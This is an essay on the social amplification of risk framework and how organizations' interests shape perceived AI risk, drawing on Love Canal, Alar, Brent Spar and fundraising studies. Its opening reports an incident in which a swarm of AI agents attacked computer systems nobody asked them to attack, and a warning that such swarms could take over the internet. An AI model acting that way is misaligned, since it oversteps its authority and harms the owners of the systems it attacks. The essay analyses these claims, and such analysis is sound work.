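# How the interests of organizations raise or lower the perceived risk of AI

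## What it means to amplify or attenuate a risk

The social amplification of risk is the process by which people and organizations strengthen (amplify) or weaken (attenuate) the public response to a hazard as they pass on information about it. Calling a response amplified or attenuated does not mean that it is too strong or too weak. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues named the process in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They were thinking mostly of nuclear power and chemical pollution, but researchers have since applied their account, the social amplification of risk framework (SARF), to vaccines, opioids, wind farms and other subjects.

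Many of the organizations that pass on such information gain or lose depending on how the public responds. Artificial intelligence is a clear example, because most people learn about its risks from companies that sell it, groups that campaign about it and researchers paid by donors to study its dangers.

A September 2026 warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, shows the difficulty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worried that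 within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

Some readers took Amodei's warnings as evidence of danger, while others took them as salesmanship. Olson (2026) called the warning too weak in the title of *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, counted the warnings as part of the industry's pitch to investors and customers, "intentional or not", because they imply that a technology able to end civilization must be good enough to buy. Richard Seymour had made a harsher argument about AI insiders in general in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), saying they are claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted for the sake of argument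 that Amodei was sincere, but pointed out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to go public.

Serazio allows that the risk and the sales pitch can both be real, which makes the case hard to judge. Amodei has an interest in what people believe about AI, but he also knows things about it that outsiders don't. How much should people believe an organization that has a stake in raising or lowering alarm? And how could anyone tell whether the resulting alarm is too great or too small?

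### How the framework works

Kasperson and colleagues, who worked at Clark University and the research group Decision Research, wanted to explain why an event that experts rate as minor can set off an enormous public response. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths equals one certain death, and society should be indifferent between them. But people also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is, whether it could end in catastrophe and whether someone is to blame. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that part of their funding came from the Nevada Nuclear Waste Project Office, which had a stake in how people respond to buried waste.

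"The Social Amplification of Risk" borrows a model from communications theory, in which a signal travels from a source through several transmitters to a receiver. The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident, a leak, the discovery of pollution or a report of exposure. People then send out risk signals, which are messages about the event from which others learn something about the hazard. These pass through amplification stations: scientists who assess the hazard, institutions that manage it, news media, activist organizations, public agencies, opinion leaders, networks of friends and colleagues, and the person who finally receives the message.

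The staff of a station can process only a fraction of the information that reaches them, so they filter it. They decode what remains, work out what it implies, and recode it as a new message for the next audience. They can change the signal both when they take it in and when they send it out. Kasperson and colleagues name three influences on the recoding: the institution's rules, the role its staff must play, and what they expect the next receiver to find interesting. An organization's incentives would enter the model here, though Kasperson and colleagues don't develop the point. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a review of later research, describes an experiment in which people passed risk messages along a chain of ten. The messages grew shorter and less accurate on the way.

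Experts can be the first to filter information about a risk, and they can do so without misstating anything. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public feared for its food and groundwater, and the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that fumes from leaded gasoline were a significant third. Politicians and journalists therefore heard from the start about cancer from food and water but not from the air.

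People who receive a message also judge its source. Kasperson and colleagues write that a statement from a group of Nobel laureates may win attention and belief almost regardless of its content, while a press release from the nuclear industry has to overcome doubts about the industry's impartiality. Once people take in a message, they interpret it with rules of thumb, attach their values to it, check their interpretation with the people around them, and decide whether to tolerate the risk or act against it.

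### Three Mile Island and indoor radon

The paper's main example of amplification is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors around the world and strengthened opposition to nuclear power.

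Kasperson and colleagues point to four attributes of information that can produce a response like this, and Three Mile Island shows most of them:

- Volume. A flood of coverage amplifies a risk even when the coverage is accurate and balanced, because it keeps attention on one hazard and brings old accidents back to mind. The sociologist Allan Mazur argued that the quantity of reporting on Three Mile Island helped to define the issue as well as describe it.
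- Dispute. When experts contradict each other in public, people conclude that nobody understands the hazard, and official spokespeople lose credibility.
- Dramatization. During the accident the media reported that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days.
- Symbolic connotations. Nuclear energy calls up mushroom clouds and a waste facility is a "dump", whereas solar power suggests warmth.

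Information about a risk shapes people's responses in several ways. Individuals interpret it using mental shortcuts and their own values. When political and social groups adopt the risk as a cause, rhetoric escalates and members hold to their side's interpretation even against new information. Places and technologies acquire a stigma that leads people to avoid them, as happened to Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State that developers had built beside a chemical dump. People also consider what an event suggests about the future, which is the subject of the next part.

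The effects then spread outward like ripples from a stone dropped in a pond, from the direct victims to the company or agency responsible, then to the rest of the industry, and sometimes to other technologies. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers at first celebrated their rivals' misfortune. Worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25%, and consumption of French cheese fell too. More recently, Cox and colleagues held workshops with members of the British public on technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air. According to the 2022 review, participants carried over their distrust from the dispute about fracking for gas, where "they told us it was safe".

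The response to a risk can change the physical hazard. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of operation.

Indoor radon is an example of attenuation. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. Kasperson and colleagues list it with smoking, driving without a seat belt and the carcinogens in peanut butter as a serious, well-documented hazard that interested the public very little. Their framework helps explain why. Radon produces no accident for reporters to cover, no company released it, and few people think of their own basement as radioactive. Kasperson and colleagues consider some attenuation indispensable because nobody could attend to every risk they meet in a day, but they warn that it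 also leads people to do too little.

### Signal value

A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people understand railways. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it to mean that nobody properly understands or controls the technology and that worse accidents will follow. Kasperson and colleagues say that an event has high "signal value" when people infer from it that a risk is new, or more serious than they had thought.

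Their 1988 paper includes a table of such events and what people are likely to conclude from each. A report that industrial gases are destroying the ozone layer leads people to think that a new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared. If waste spreads from a hazardous site, they conclude that the managers have lost control, and if scientists disagree over a study of disease, they conclude that the experts don't understand the hazard. When regulators or corporate officials resign "in conscience", people conclude that the managers are hiding the risks and can't be trusted. In the last example, regulators reassure people that a contaminant in the water poses very low risks compared with other risks, and people conclude that the regulators don't care who gets hurt.

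Both of these last examples are relevant to AI. Resignations with a public warning have become a familiar part of the AI debate, and one, by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, made headlines in the same month as Amodei's essay. The reassurance is a caution for anyone who wants to play down a risk, since a badly judged attempt can amplify it.

Amodei's use of the agent incident is an argument from signal value. He grants that the event did hardly any harm and asks readers to consider what it suggests is coming. The concept of signal value doesn't determine whether he is right, since people can infer too much from a small accident but can also correctly recognize a near miss as a warning of disaster.

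### Amplified compared with what?

Anyone who says that the public has attenuated the risk of radon needs a standard to compare its response with, and Kasperson and colleagues are inconsistent about what that standard is. They deny that a fixed one exists, writing that there is "no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk" because risk has meaning only through how people think about the world. Yet they set out to explain why risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts" provoke strong public reactions, and they describe attenuation as a source of "underestimation", which presupposes a correct estimate. Elsewhere they treat amplification as a corrective. They argue that a technical analysis of Three Mile Island that counts only deaths and damage omits the lost trust and the economic costs, and that a strong public response makes the assessment more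 complete.

Rayner (1988), in *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity*, and the sociologist Arie Rip both criticized the idea of amplification in the same journal issue that introduced it. *Managing the social amplification of risk* (Busby and Onggo, 2012) summarizes their objections. Rayner objected that the idea assumes a signal of some definite strength exists outside society and that society then distorts it, which is hard to believe where the experts disagree or where nobody has much expertise. Rip was concerned that risk managers who believe in amplification will try to correct the public when the mistake may be in the expert assessment.

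*It was like the Titanic*, a blog post from the James Hutton Institute in Scotland, notes that researchers often look for amplification by counting words in the media, such as mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter. But the framework doesn't define a right amount of attention, so it can't be used to determine how many mentions are too many. People may agree on the proper level of concern only afterwards, as they did after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, when they broadly accepted that the danger had received too little notice. The post adds that the terms are useful weapons, because calling a risk amplified stigmatizes those who worry about it, while calling it attenuated is a way to demand that someone do more.

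In *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, Busby and Duckett (2012) propose that amplification is something people attribute to each other to explain why others worry more or less than they do. People can make this attribution without knowing the true level of risk, and they did so long before 1988, with clichés such as "crying wolf" and "scare-mongering".

Busby and Onggo's evidence comes from ten focus groups and 13 interviews about bird flu and other diseases that pass from animals to humans. The participants included farmers, vets, officials, virologists, journalists, retired people and mothers of young children. The researchers had expected lay people to correct their first impressions against authoritative statements, but found no evidence that they did. Participants kept their own views and explained other people's as exaggerated or underplayed, and experts did this in much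 the same way as the public. Participants attributed the supposed errors to how others form beliefs, their character, their circumstances, the structure of society, or deliberate strategy. One group saw a 2007 outbreak of bird flu at Holton, in England, as a serious danger and explained the official reassurance as a conspiracy between government and industry. Some participants thought the media had an incentive to sensationalize the disease, while others, particularly virologists, thought journalists had underplayed it out of ignorance.

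Busby and Onggo then built a computer simulation of two actors who discount each other's views this way. The discounting drove their views considerably further apart, and in more complex versions public anxiety stayed higher and economic activity stayed lower indefinitely after the outbreak ended. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, which came from watching people argue.

The dispute over Amodei's essay fits their account well. Seymour accuses the AI insiders of amplifying the risk for strategic reasons, while Olson thinks that Amodei has said too little. Neither accusation requires an agreed figure for the risk.

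The attribution theory is less useful to someone who has to decide what to believe. People can accuse each other of exaggeration whether the hazard is large or small, and Busby and Onggo allow that some beliefs will prove more correct than others. A modest use of "amplify" also avoids Rayner's objection. Saying that a newspaper amplified the news of a leak can simply mean that people responded more strongly than they would have without the newspaper. Deciding whether they responded too strongly requires evidence about the leak.

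### The missing baseline for AI

For most older hazards that evidence accumulates. Statisticians count deaths on the roads, engineers count accidents per year of reactor operation, and people who disagreed about bird flu could wait and see how many fell ill. Early estimates may be badly wrong, but they improve as the record grows. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of control over the future, has no such record, and the first such catastrophe would come too late to help. Incidents like the one Amodei describes are evidence about how AI agents misbehave, but people disagree about the long extrapolation from a break-in to a catastrophe.

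Expert estimates don't fill the gap. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports on a letter in which the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of alarmism and quoted figures from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, thought it more than 10% likely that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. These figures describe different outcomes, and neither is based on a count of past cases. Moreno saw such statements as a sign of an "instinct to wreak havoc" on public discussion, but anyone who accepted either number would have to conclude that the public was much too calm.

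Opinion polls can also be read as showing either amplification or attenuation. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, taken in late May and early June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to bring about human extinction, but 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Readers who find extinction far-fetched will see amplification in the 27%, while those who take it seriously will see attenuation in the 6%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. This doesn't show that alarm nearly tripled over the summer, because people can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely.

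### Testing the framework

Kasperson and colleagues presented their account in 1988 as a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. *Social amplification of risk* (1989), a conference paper from Clark University, was an early test. The researchers used a database of 128 hazard events, most of them from the previous ten years, to examine how physical consequences, media coverage and public perceptions of risk contribute to social and economic effects. They concluded that amplification substantially shaped these effects, and found that it was systematically related to the characteristics of the hazard and the event. The second finding fits poorly with the idea that public alarm is arbitrary, or that a clever enough campaigner could attach it to anything.

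This test came from the framework's own proponents, as most of the 1988 authors worked at Clark. Such comparisons also have trouble separating cause from effect, because journalists give more coverage to events that already have large social and economic consequences.

Later researchers have worked around the missing baseline by comparing risks with each other. In *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025), Bryce, Dowling and colleagues collected 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021 by searching for general terms such as "harm" and "uncertainty" instead of the names of particular hazards. They identified 14 events that stood out from ordinary risk news. They also found that coverage of COVID-19 reduced the coverage of other risks, so one hazard can attenuate another without anyone intending it. The method measures how much attention a risk receives relative to other risks,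 but it can't show how much attention the risk deserves. Bryce and colleagues also cite earlier complaints that researchers lack plain criteria for judging whether amplification has occurred.

Kasperson and colleagues (2022) address a more basic complaint, that the framework can't be tested. Researchers can call a strong public reaction amplified and a weak one attenuated. The framework fits the strong reaction to Three Mile Island and the weak reaction to radon, but it would fit equally well if those reactions had been reversed. Critics conclude that it is useful at most for describing some risks after the event. Kasperson and colleagues agree that SARF is a framework, not a theory, and that it doesn't predict social outcomes. Its defenders reply that it doesn't need to, because it helps researchers organize what they know and form narrower, testable hypotheses. That seems a fair defense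 of SARF as a checklist, but it means SARF alone can't show that a particular organization has exaggerated a risk.

Another weakness of SARF is that it gives little emphasis to economic incentives, according to a study of the American opioid crisis that the reviewers summarize. The study found that economic and social research can better examine these incentives directly. The 1988 model includes both companies that earn money from a hazard and issue entrepreneurs, who gain members or influence by getting a problem onto the public agenda, as amplification stations, but it leaves out what they stand to gain.

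## Issue entrepreneurs and what they gain from alarm

Issue entrepreneurs, whether people or groups, can gain money, members, standing and influence when the problem they campaign on reaches the public agenda, but they need not have a bad motive. Parents who campaign for a road crossing after an accident are issue entrepreneurs, and so is a trade association that campaigns against lawsuits.

Scholars use several similar terms. In the 1960s the sociologist Howard Becker wrote about moral entrepreneurs, who want society to adopt a rule, such as a ban on alcohol. He noticed that when the officials who enforce the rule ask for money, they must show both that their work succeeds and that the problem hasn't gone away. In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon described policy entrepreneurs, who already have a favorite solution and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem that politicians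 want to solve.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, added the availability entrepreneur, defined as someone who draws attention to vivid cases to make a problem seem common or urgent. For example, companies that want limits on lawsuits publicize unusually large damages awards, and environmental groups publicize Chernobyl. Their definition allows for any mixture of selfish and altruistic motives. One campaigner can fit all of these descriptions, but only the term "issue entrepreneur" emphasizes what the campaigner gains.

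### How an availability cascade works

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim about a risk, which makes examples easier to recall and the claim more believable, so more people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein identify two motives that keep the cascade going.

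People join a cascade of alarm from two motives, one informational and one reputational. Someone who knows little about chemical waste hears her neighbors say that the water is dangerous and reasonably assumes that they know something. When she repeats the claim, the next person hears it from one more apparent witness. Eventually hundreds of people can hold a belief for which only a few ever had evidence. Other people doubt the claim but keep quiet, or pretend to agree, to avoid disapproval. Their silence makes the belief look unanimous, which persuades more people who have no information of their own. Neither motive is irrational. A cascade can stay small, within one town or one circle of activists.

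Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local board of education for one dollar. A school and more than 200 houses were then built there. The canal overflowed in 1976, and officials later detected low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. In early 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that the levels were not threatening and the water was safe to drink.

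That June a local housewife, Lois Gibbs, read frightening newspaper stories and began taking a petition door to door. As president of the homeowners' association, she urged residents to report every suspected symptom, even five pimples where there had been three the month before. Later she and her neighbors took a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol, which she called "a way of keeping us in the news".

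The informational motive was strong because the health department gave residents numbers without explaining them, so people relied on each other's interpretations. The reputational motive affected officials most. Residents screamed at Governor Hugh Carey that he was a murderer while he was fighting a close election, and people who questioned the evidence risked being accused of joining a cover-up. The state agreed in August 1978 to relocate 239 families. In 1980 a study reported chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before other scientists had reviewed it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. A panel Carey had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this changed little. President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean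 up waste sites.

Kuran and Sunstein write that nobody has proved that the waste posed a significant risk to anyone. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund, while smoking killed about 400,000 Americans a year and governments spent very little on preventing it. Kuran and Sunstein's sources also deserve some scrutiny. They cite a booklet on "unfounded health scares" for the statement that later health studies found nothing abnormal. Its publisher, the American Council on Science and Health, has taken money from industry. Much of their narrative comes from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist known for doubting environmental alarms, although they also rely on Gibbs's memoirs.

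Kuran and Sunstein write that availability campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy and starting debate about neglected problems, and they count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. They propose giving officials more protection from sudden public pressure through peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of risks.

In *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, the legal writers Walker Wilson and Fuchs (2009) think this is still too harsh. They argue that environmental availability campaigns do more good than harm, and they count among the benefits Superfund, the ban on the pesticide DDT, and the Oil Pollution Act, which followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill. They say it is sensible for people to judge a danger by past encounters with it when they have no better data. Congress also tends to do nothing, because partisan resistance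 and demands for more proof can hold up a bill indefinitely, and public pressure can break the deadlock.

Part of this dispute comes from asking different questions. Kuran and Sunstein mainly ask whether the waste harmed the people of Love Canal, while Walker Wilson and Fuchs ask whether the country needed a law on abandoned waste. The country could have needed the law even if the waste did no harm there, and the EPA was already working on such a law before the headlines of 1978. The two sides still disagree over whether Superfund was worth its cost and whether vividness is a good way to choose which problems to solve. On the second point, Walker Wilson and Fuchs concede that people underestimate slow, cumulative harms such as industrial emissions, which rarely produce a memorable event.

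### Four routes from interest to message

An organization that gains from alarm can raise it in at least four ways. The most obvious is deliberate exaggeration, in which staff give a figure they know is too high or express certainty they don't have. Critics usually mean this when they accuse a group of scaremongering, and it is hard to prove because it depends on what the speakers knew. The other three don't require anyone to say anything false.

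Groups can choose which topic to talk about. In *Mandatory disclosure of managerial contracts in NGOs*, Kopel and Marini (2022) built a mathematical model of two charities, or nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), that compete for donations and divide their time between fundraising and their projects. When donors strongly prefer one project and the charities can see how their rivals pay their managers, both charities tend to choose the popular project more than is best for society. The result is theoretical, but Kopel and Marini cite other research that found real charities cluster in a similar way. The public would then hear a lot about the popular cause and little about the other, even if every statement about both were accurate.

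Organizations can also raise alarm through their choice of wording. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, campaigned against Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. Using early results from animal tests, it estimated that between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children would develop cancer. That is about one in every 4,200 children exposed, which sounds much less alarming. The television program *60 Minutes* instead told viewers that Alar was the most potent cancer-causing chemical in the food supply. Even the most potent chemical can endanger hardly anyone, because the danger also depends on how much of it people eat.

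NRDC's estimate of the risk was also disputed. The EPA put it at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, a sixtieth of NRDC's figure. Critics said that NRDC had made extreme assumptions about what children eat, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. By then the demand for apples had fallen sharply, and growers in Washington State had lost at least $125 million in six months. Kuran and Sunstein regard this as another harmful cascade, but they acknowledge a competing view from David Rall and Philip Landrigan, who wrote in 1998 that the case against Alar rested on solid science. Even the EPA's lowest figure implies roughly 80 to 100 cases of cancer among the children NRDC counted. People can reasonably disagree about whether that justified a national campaign.

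The last route is a selection effect, a bias that arises from who joins, who receives funding or who gets a hearing. Suppose that 1,000 experts study a technology and give different probabilities that it will cause a catastrophe. Some of them join an organization that warns about it, and those who worry more are more likely to join:

| Experts | Probability they give | Share who join | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
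| 200 | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| 300 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| 300 | 10% | 5% | 15 |
| 150 | 30% | 30% | 45 |
| 50 | 60% | 60% | 30 |

The 1,000 experts give an average probability of 11.6%. The 93 members give an average of about 36%, three times as high, though nobody has lied, exaggerated or changed their mind. Four in five members put the probability at 30% or more, compared with one in five of all the experts. A journalist who calls the organization will therefore get an honest answer that badly misrepresents the profession's overall view.

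Selection can also work in the other direction. If a trade association for the same technology attracted 60% of the least worried group, 30% of the next and 5% of the middle one, its 225 members would average 2.4%.

In this example, the agreement of the organization's 93 members adds little evidence, because people joined partly on the basis of their opinion. The organization may still be right. The 11.6% is an average of opinions, not a measurement of the danger, and the experts at 60% may be the ones who have studied the problem longest. In that case the selected group would be closer to the truth than the profession. The members' reasons may be excellent, but an outsider can only find out by examining them or by asking experts who didn't join.

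Joining an organization may further raise its members' estimates of AI risk. If members talk mostly to each other, a small informational cascade can push their estimates up, and those who come to doubt the cause have a reputational motive to say nothing.

### Does alarm bring in money?

Many fundraisers evidently believe that frightening people helps raise money, but experiments support this only modestly.

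Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, tested real fundraising letters with the Ohio branch of NARAL, an abortion rights group. They randomly chose 9,000 women from registered Democrats who were not members of the group and lived in the six zip codes with the most members. Each woman got one of three letters. The control letter described the group and asked for money. The threat letter added that powerful members of Congress were working to restrict abortion, and the opportunity letter added that powerful members were working to make it easier to obtain. All three came with a postcard to President Clinton for the women to sign and return.

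About 7,700 letters arrived. Six of the women who received the control letter gave money (0.23%), compared with 11 for the threat letter (0.43%) and 10 for the opportunity letter (0.39%). Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increases donations and opportunity doesn't. But the threat and opportunity letters differed by only one donor, and the effect of the threat letter was only marginally significant, even by a lenient one-tailed test. Women returned more postcards after the opportunity letter (39) than after the control letter (28) or the threat letter (23).

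Miller and Krosnick had also found in earlier surveys that people gave more when they felt threatened. They suspected that their letter experiment understated the effect, because the women in it had already received many letters from NARAL and may have developed "threat fatigue". If so, alarm might help a group recruit new members but be less useful for keeping them active.

Later research hasn't settled whether negative information motivates political behavior more than positive information. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson call the evidence mixed and say that recent get-out-the-vote experiments found little difference between the two. Cruz Nichols, who studied political messages to Latinos, argues that a threat alone can leave people feeling unable to respond, and that campaigners may do better if they combine it with something to hope for.

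An experiment on climate change provided even less evidence that fear increases donations. In *Feeling guilty, anxious or still hopeful?*, Bechtoldt, Keller and colleagues recruited 301 students in Mainz, Germany, who earned up to €10 and could give some of it to an environmental charity that plants trees. Before deciding, they watched a video of about four minutes, either one meant to produce hope, anxiety or guilt, or a neutral one about the reflection of sunlight. In the neutral group 60% gave something, compared with 56% after the hopeful video, 61% after the anxious one and 71% after the guilty one. None of the three emotional groups differed significantly from the neutral group in this simple comparison.

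After adjusting for other characteristics of the students, Bechtoldt and colleagues estimated that guilt raised the chance of giving by 14 percentage points, though this could well be due to chance. Among those who gave, anxious students gave €0.76 less than the neutral group and hopeful students €0.96 less. The videos may have changed who gave as well as how much, so these differences need careful interpretation. Still, there is no sign here that anxiety increases donations. Yet when the researchers analyzed German charities' web pages, they found that appeals to hope, anxiety and guilt were all common.

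*Efficacy and Action* (Anspach and Draguljić, 2024) tested messages about what supporters can achieve in two online experiments, with 685 and 852 participants, using invented campaigns about plastic pollution and children's education. The messages described what one person had achieved, what a social group could achieve or the organization's successes. They often made people more likely to say that they would donate, volunteer or sign a petition, but when participants were given real opportunities to do so, the messages changed their behavior only in limited circumstances. A survey that asks people whether an alarming appeal would move them to give is therefore weak evidence that it would.

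There is stronger evidence that organizations gain from attention, whatever emotion it involves. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2026) analyzes 2,512 campaigns by 731 NGOs against 523 American companies, using the timing of the annual meetings at which shareholders vote. Reporters pay most attention on the day of the meeting, but most shareholders have already voted by then. Before Microsoft's 2023 meeting, for example, more than 85% of the votes were in. An NGO that wants to change the result should therefore campaign weeks or months earlier, while one that wants publicity should campaign on the day.

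NGOs were five to six times more likely to campaign in the week of a company's shareholder meeting than in other weeks. Their first campaigns tended to fall at the meeting, and later ones came progressively earlier. When inexperienced groups campaigned on the day of the meeting, negative news about the company clearly increased, and searches for the group's name seemed to rise too. Younger groups that did this also received more donations, but older groups did not. Meeting-day campaigns had no detectable effect on the votes. Campaigns a month before the meeting raised a related shareholder proposal's chance of success by about three percentage points. When established groups campaigned three to six months ahead, the company's environmental and social ratings improved by about 2% over the following year.

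Fioretti and colleagues conclude that exposure is the only rational strategy for a new group until shareholders find it credible, and that established groups can pursue influence instead. The donation data cover only 115 American NGOs and are annual, so they can't link a gift to a particular campaign. More than half of the NGOs ran just one campaign in the data, so the pattern over time comes from a minority. The timing of a campaign isn't evidence about its accuracy, since a group can tell the exact truth on the day when most reporters are listening. But it does suggest that an unknown organization has a stronger reason than a famous one to seek publicity.

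### Brent Spar

Greenpeace was the most searched-for NGO in Fioretti and colleagues' data, and it was already famous in 1995, when it made one of the best-known errors in environmental campaigning. The oil company Shell wanted to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in deep water northwest of Scotland. Greenpeace activists occupied it on April 30. After a boycott of Shell's gasoline in Europe, the company gave up the plan on June 20.

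*Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology* (Schoon, 1995) reports that Greenpeace relied almost entirely on Shell's published figures for the toxic substances on board the Brent Spar buoy during its campaign. But at the height of the campaign, the group claimed that the buoy could hold more than 5,000 tons of oil. Activists had lowered containers down vent pipes leading to the storage tanks, and concluded from the samples that the top 60 feet of the 300-foot tanks was oil. They had forgotten to allow for the length of the pipes, so the containers had probably collected oil trapped in a pipe and never reached the tank.

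Greenpeace apologized to Shell in early September. In October the Norwegian certification body Det Norske Veritas, which Shell had hired to make an independent inventory, estimated that 75 to 100 metric tons of hydrocarbons remained on the buoy (*DNV inventories contaminants on Brent loading buoy*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1995). Greenpeace's figure was more than 50 times too high. Shell's estimate of 53 tons was too low but far closer (*Study Finds Shell Underestimated Oil Threat*, Los Angeles Times, 1995).

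Tim Eggar, the British energy minister, said that the media had been "conned", while Greenpeace's head of science called the error minor. The way the error arose suggests a mistake rather than a tactic, since forgetting the length of a pipe is a believable blunder. Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995) quotes the letter of apology from Peter Melchett, the group's British director, who said that Greenpeace had often stressed that the sampling wasn't definitive. But he admitted that he had given Shell's board a specific quantity without that caution on June 19, one day before Shell backed down. The boycott was already well under way by then, so the figure can't have started it and is unlikely to have been the campaign's central trick.

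The apology is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. Greenpeace discovered the error after corresponding with Det Norske Veritas, and The Independent's *Better to blunder than to lie* (1995) observed that someone was bound to find it anyway. An organization that had lied might well have apologized too, to get ahead of the inventory, and an apology is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest organization would have been less likely to make it.

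Some errors may fall between mistake and tactic. Campaigners who expect to find a lot of oil may accept a high reading and double-check a low one. Nobody in such a group lies, but its published errors will tend to overstate the amount. Detecting this habit requires a record of many corrections. Carelessness alone is a poor explanation if a group's mistakes nearly always make the danger look bigger, or if a company's nearly always make it look smaller.

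Greenpeace's case against sinking the Brent Spar buoy didn't depend on how much oil it held, because the group opposed dumping waste at sea on principle. Two scientists at a government-funded marine laboratory also criticized Shell's assumptions about the deep sea. By contrast, Rice (1996) summed up his view on the title page of *The beached buoy* as Shell being right for the wrong reasons. Renn had helped write the original paper on social amplification. In *The Brent Spar Controversy*, Löfstedt and Renn (1997) thought the sinking would probably have gone unnoticed if Greenpeace and the media had not amplified it and if Shell and the government had inspired more trust.

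The error damaged Greenpeace's credibility, according to Reuters Events, and the group has complained of a persistent myth that it was wrong about the whole affair. But Shell did not revive its plan after Greenpeace apologized, so the group kept its victory. The Independent argued that supporters would forgive an honest mistake, but that a proven lie would ruin an organization that relies on being believed. Greenpeace had an income of $131 million the previous year, much of which depended on that trust.

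The risk of being caught restrains exaggeration best when the speaker has a reputation to lose and someone will soon check the claim. Both conditions held for the Brent Spar, where an inspector could measure the oil within months. A group that expects to run a single campaign has less to lose. A group that warns of a catastrophe decades away may never have its claim checked, and neither may a company that promises there will be no catastrophe.

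## Why organizations that work on risk may understate it

Public alarm about a problem benefits issue entrepreneurs but hurts many organizations that work on risk. A risk-focused organization is one whose main work is to study, assess, manage or warn about a risk, which includes safety regulators as well as campaign groups. A regulator that announces a serious danger may have to explain why it didn't notice sooner. Institutional incentives, meaning what an organization gains or loses by what it says about a risk, can therefore favor reassurance even when all its staff are honest.

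Organizations that depend on someone else's money have an incentive to understate risk. The sociologist William Freudenburg gives an example from Nevada in *Nothing Recedes Like Success* (1992). Congress had told the Department of Energy to study a single site there for the country's most radioactive waste, and the state used federal money to run its own studies of the site. Congress halved the state's agreed funding for 1989, then cut the reduced amount by about 90% the next year. One argument for the cuts was that the department's own research was already excellent, but the Secretary of Energy later announced that the research program had to start over. Freudenburg had worked on a study for Nevada's nuclear waste agency, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

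Regulators also depend on companies for information, much as outside evaluators of AI models depend on developers for access. Regulators spend more time with the industry than with the public, and some later take better-paid jobs in it. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or some firms in it, shapes the rules to its own advantage. Freudenburg describes a subtler pressure on regulators, who often have to set a threshold between safe and unsafe exposure even though science rarely establishes one. The industry can estimate fairly precisely what a strict limit would cost, while the benefits are open to debate.

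Companies can pay scientists to look for errors that make an estimate of risk too high. Few citizens' groups, other than large national ones, can pay anyone to look for errors that make it too low. If people mostly correct the errors that make estimates too high, the estimates will drift downward even if each correction is right.

Experts may also stay quiet to protect a reputation for sober judgment. Freudenburg describes an employee who knows of a problem that has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. That risk is very high, but an employee who reports it will probably seem to have raised a false alarm, because there is a 70% chance that the disaster never happens. Some researchers think a similar fear of seeming alarmist has made climate scientists too restrained.

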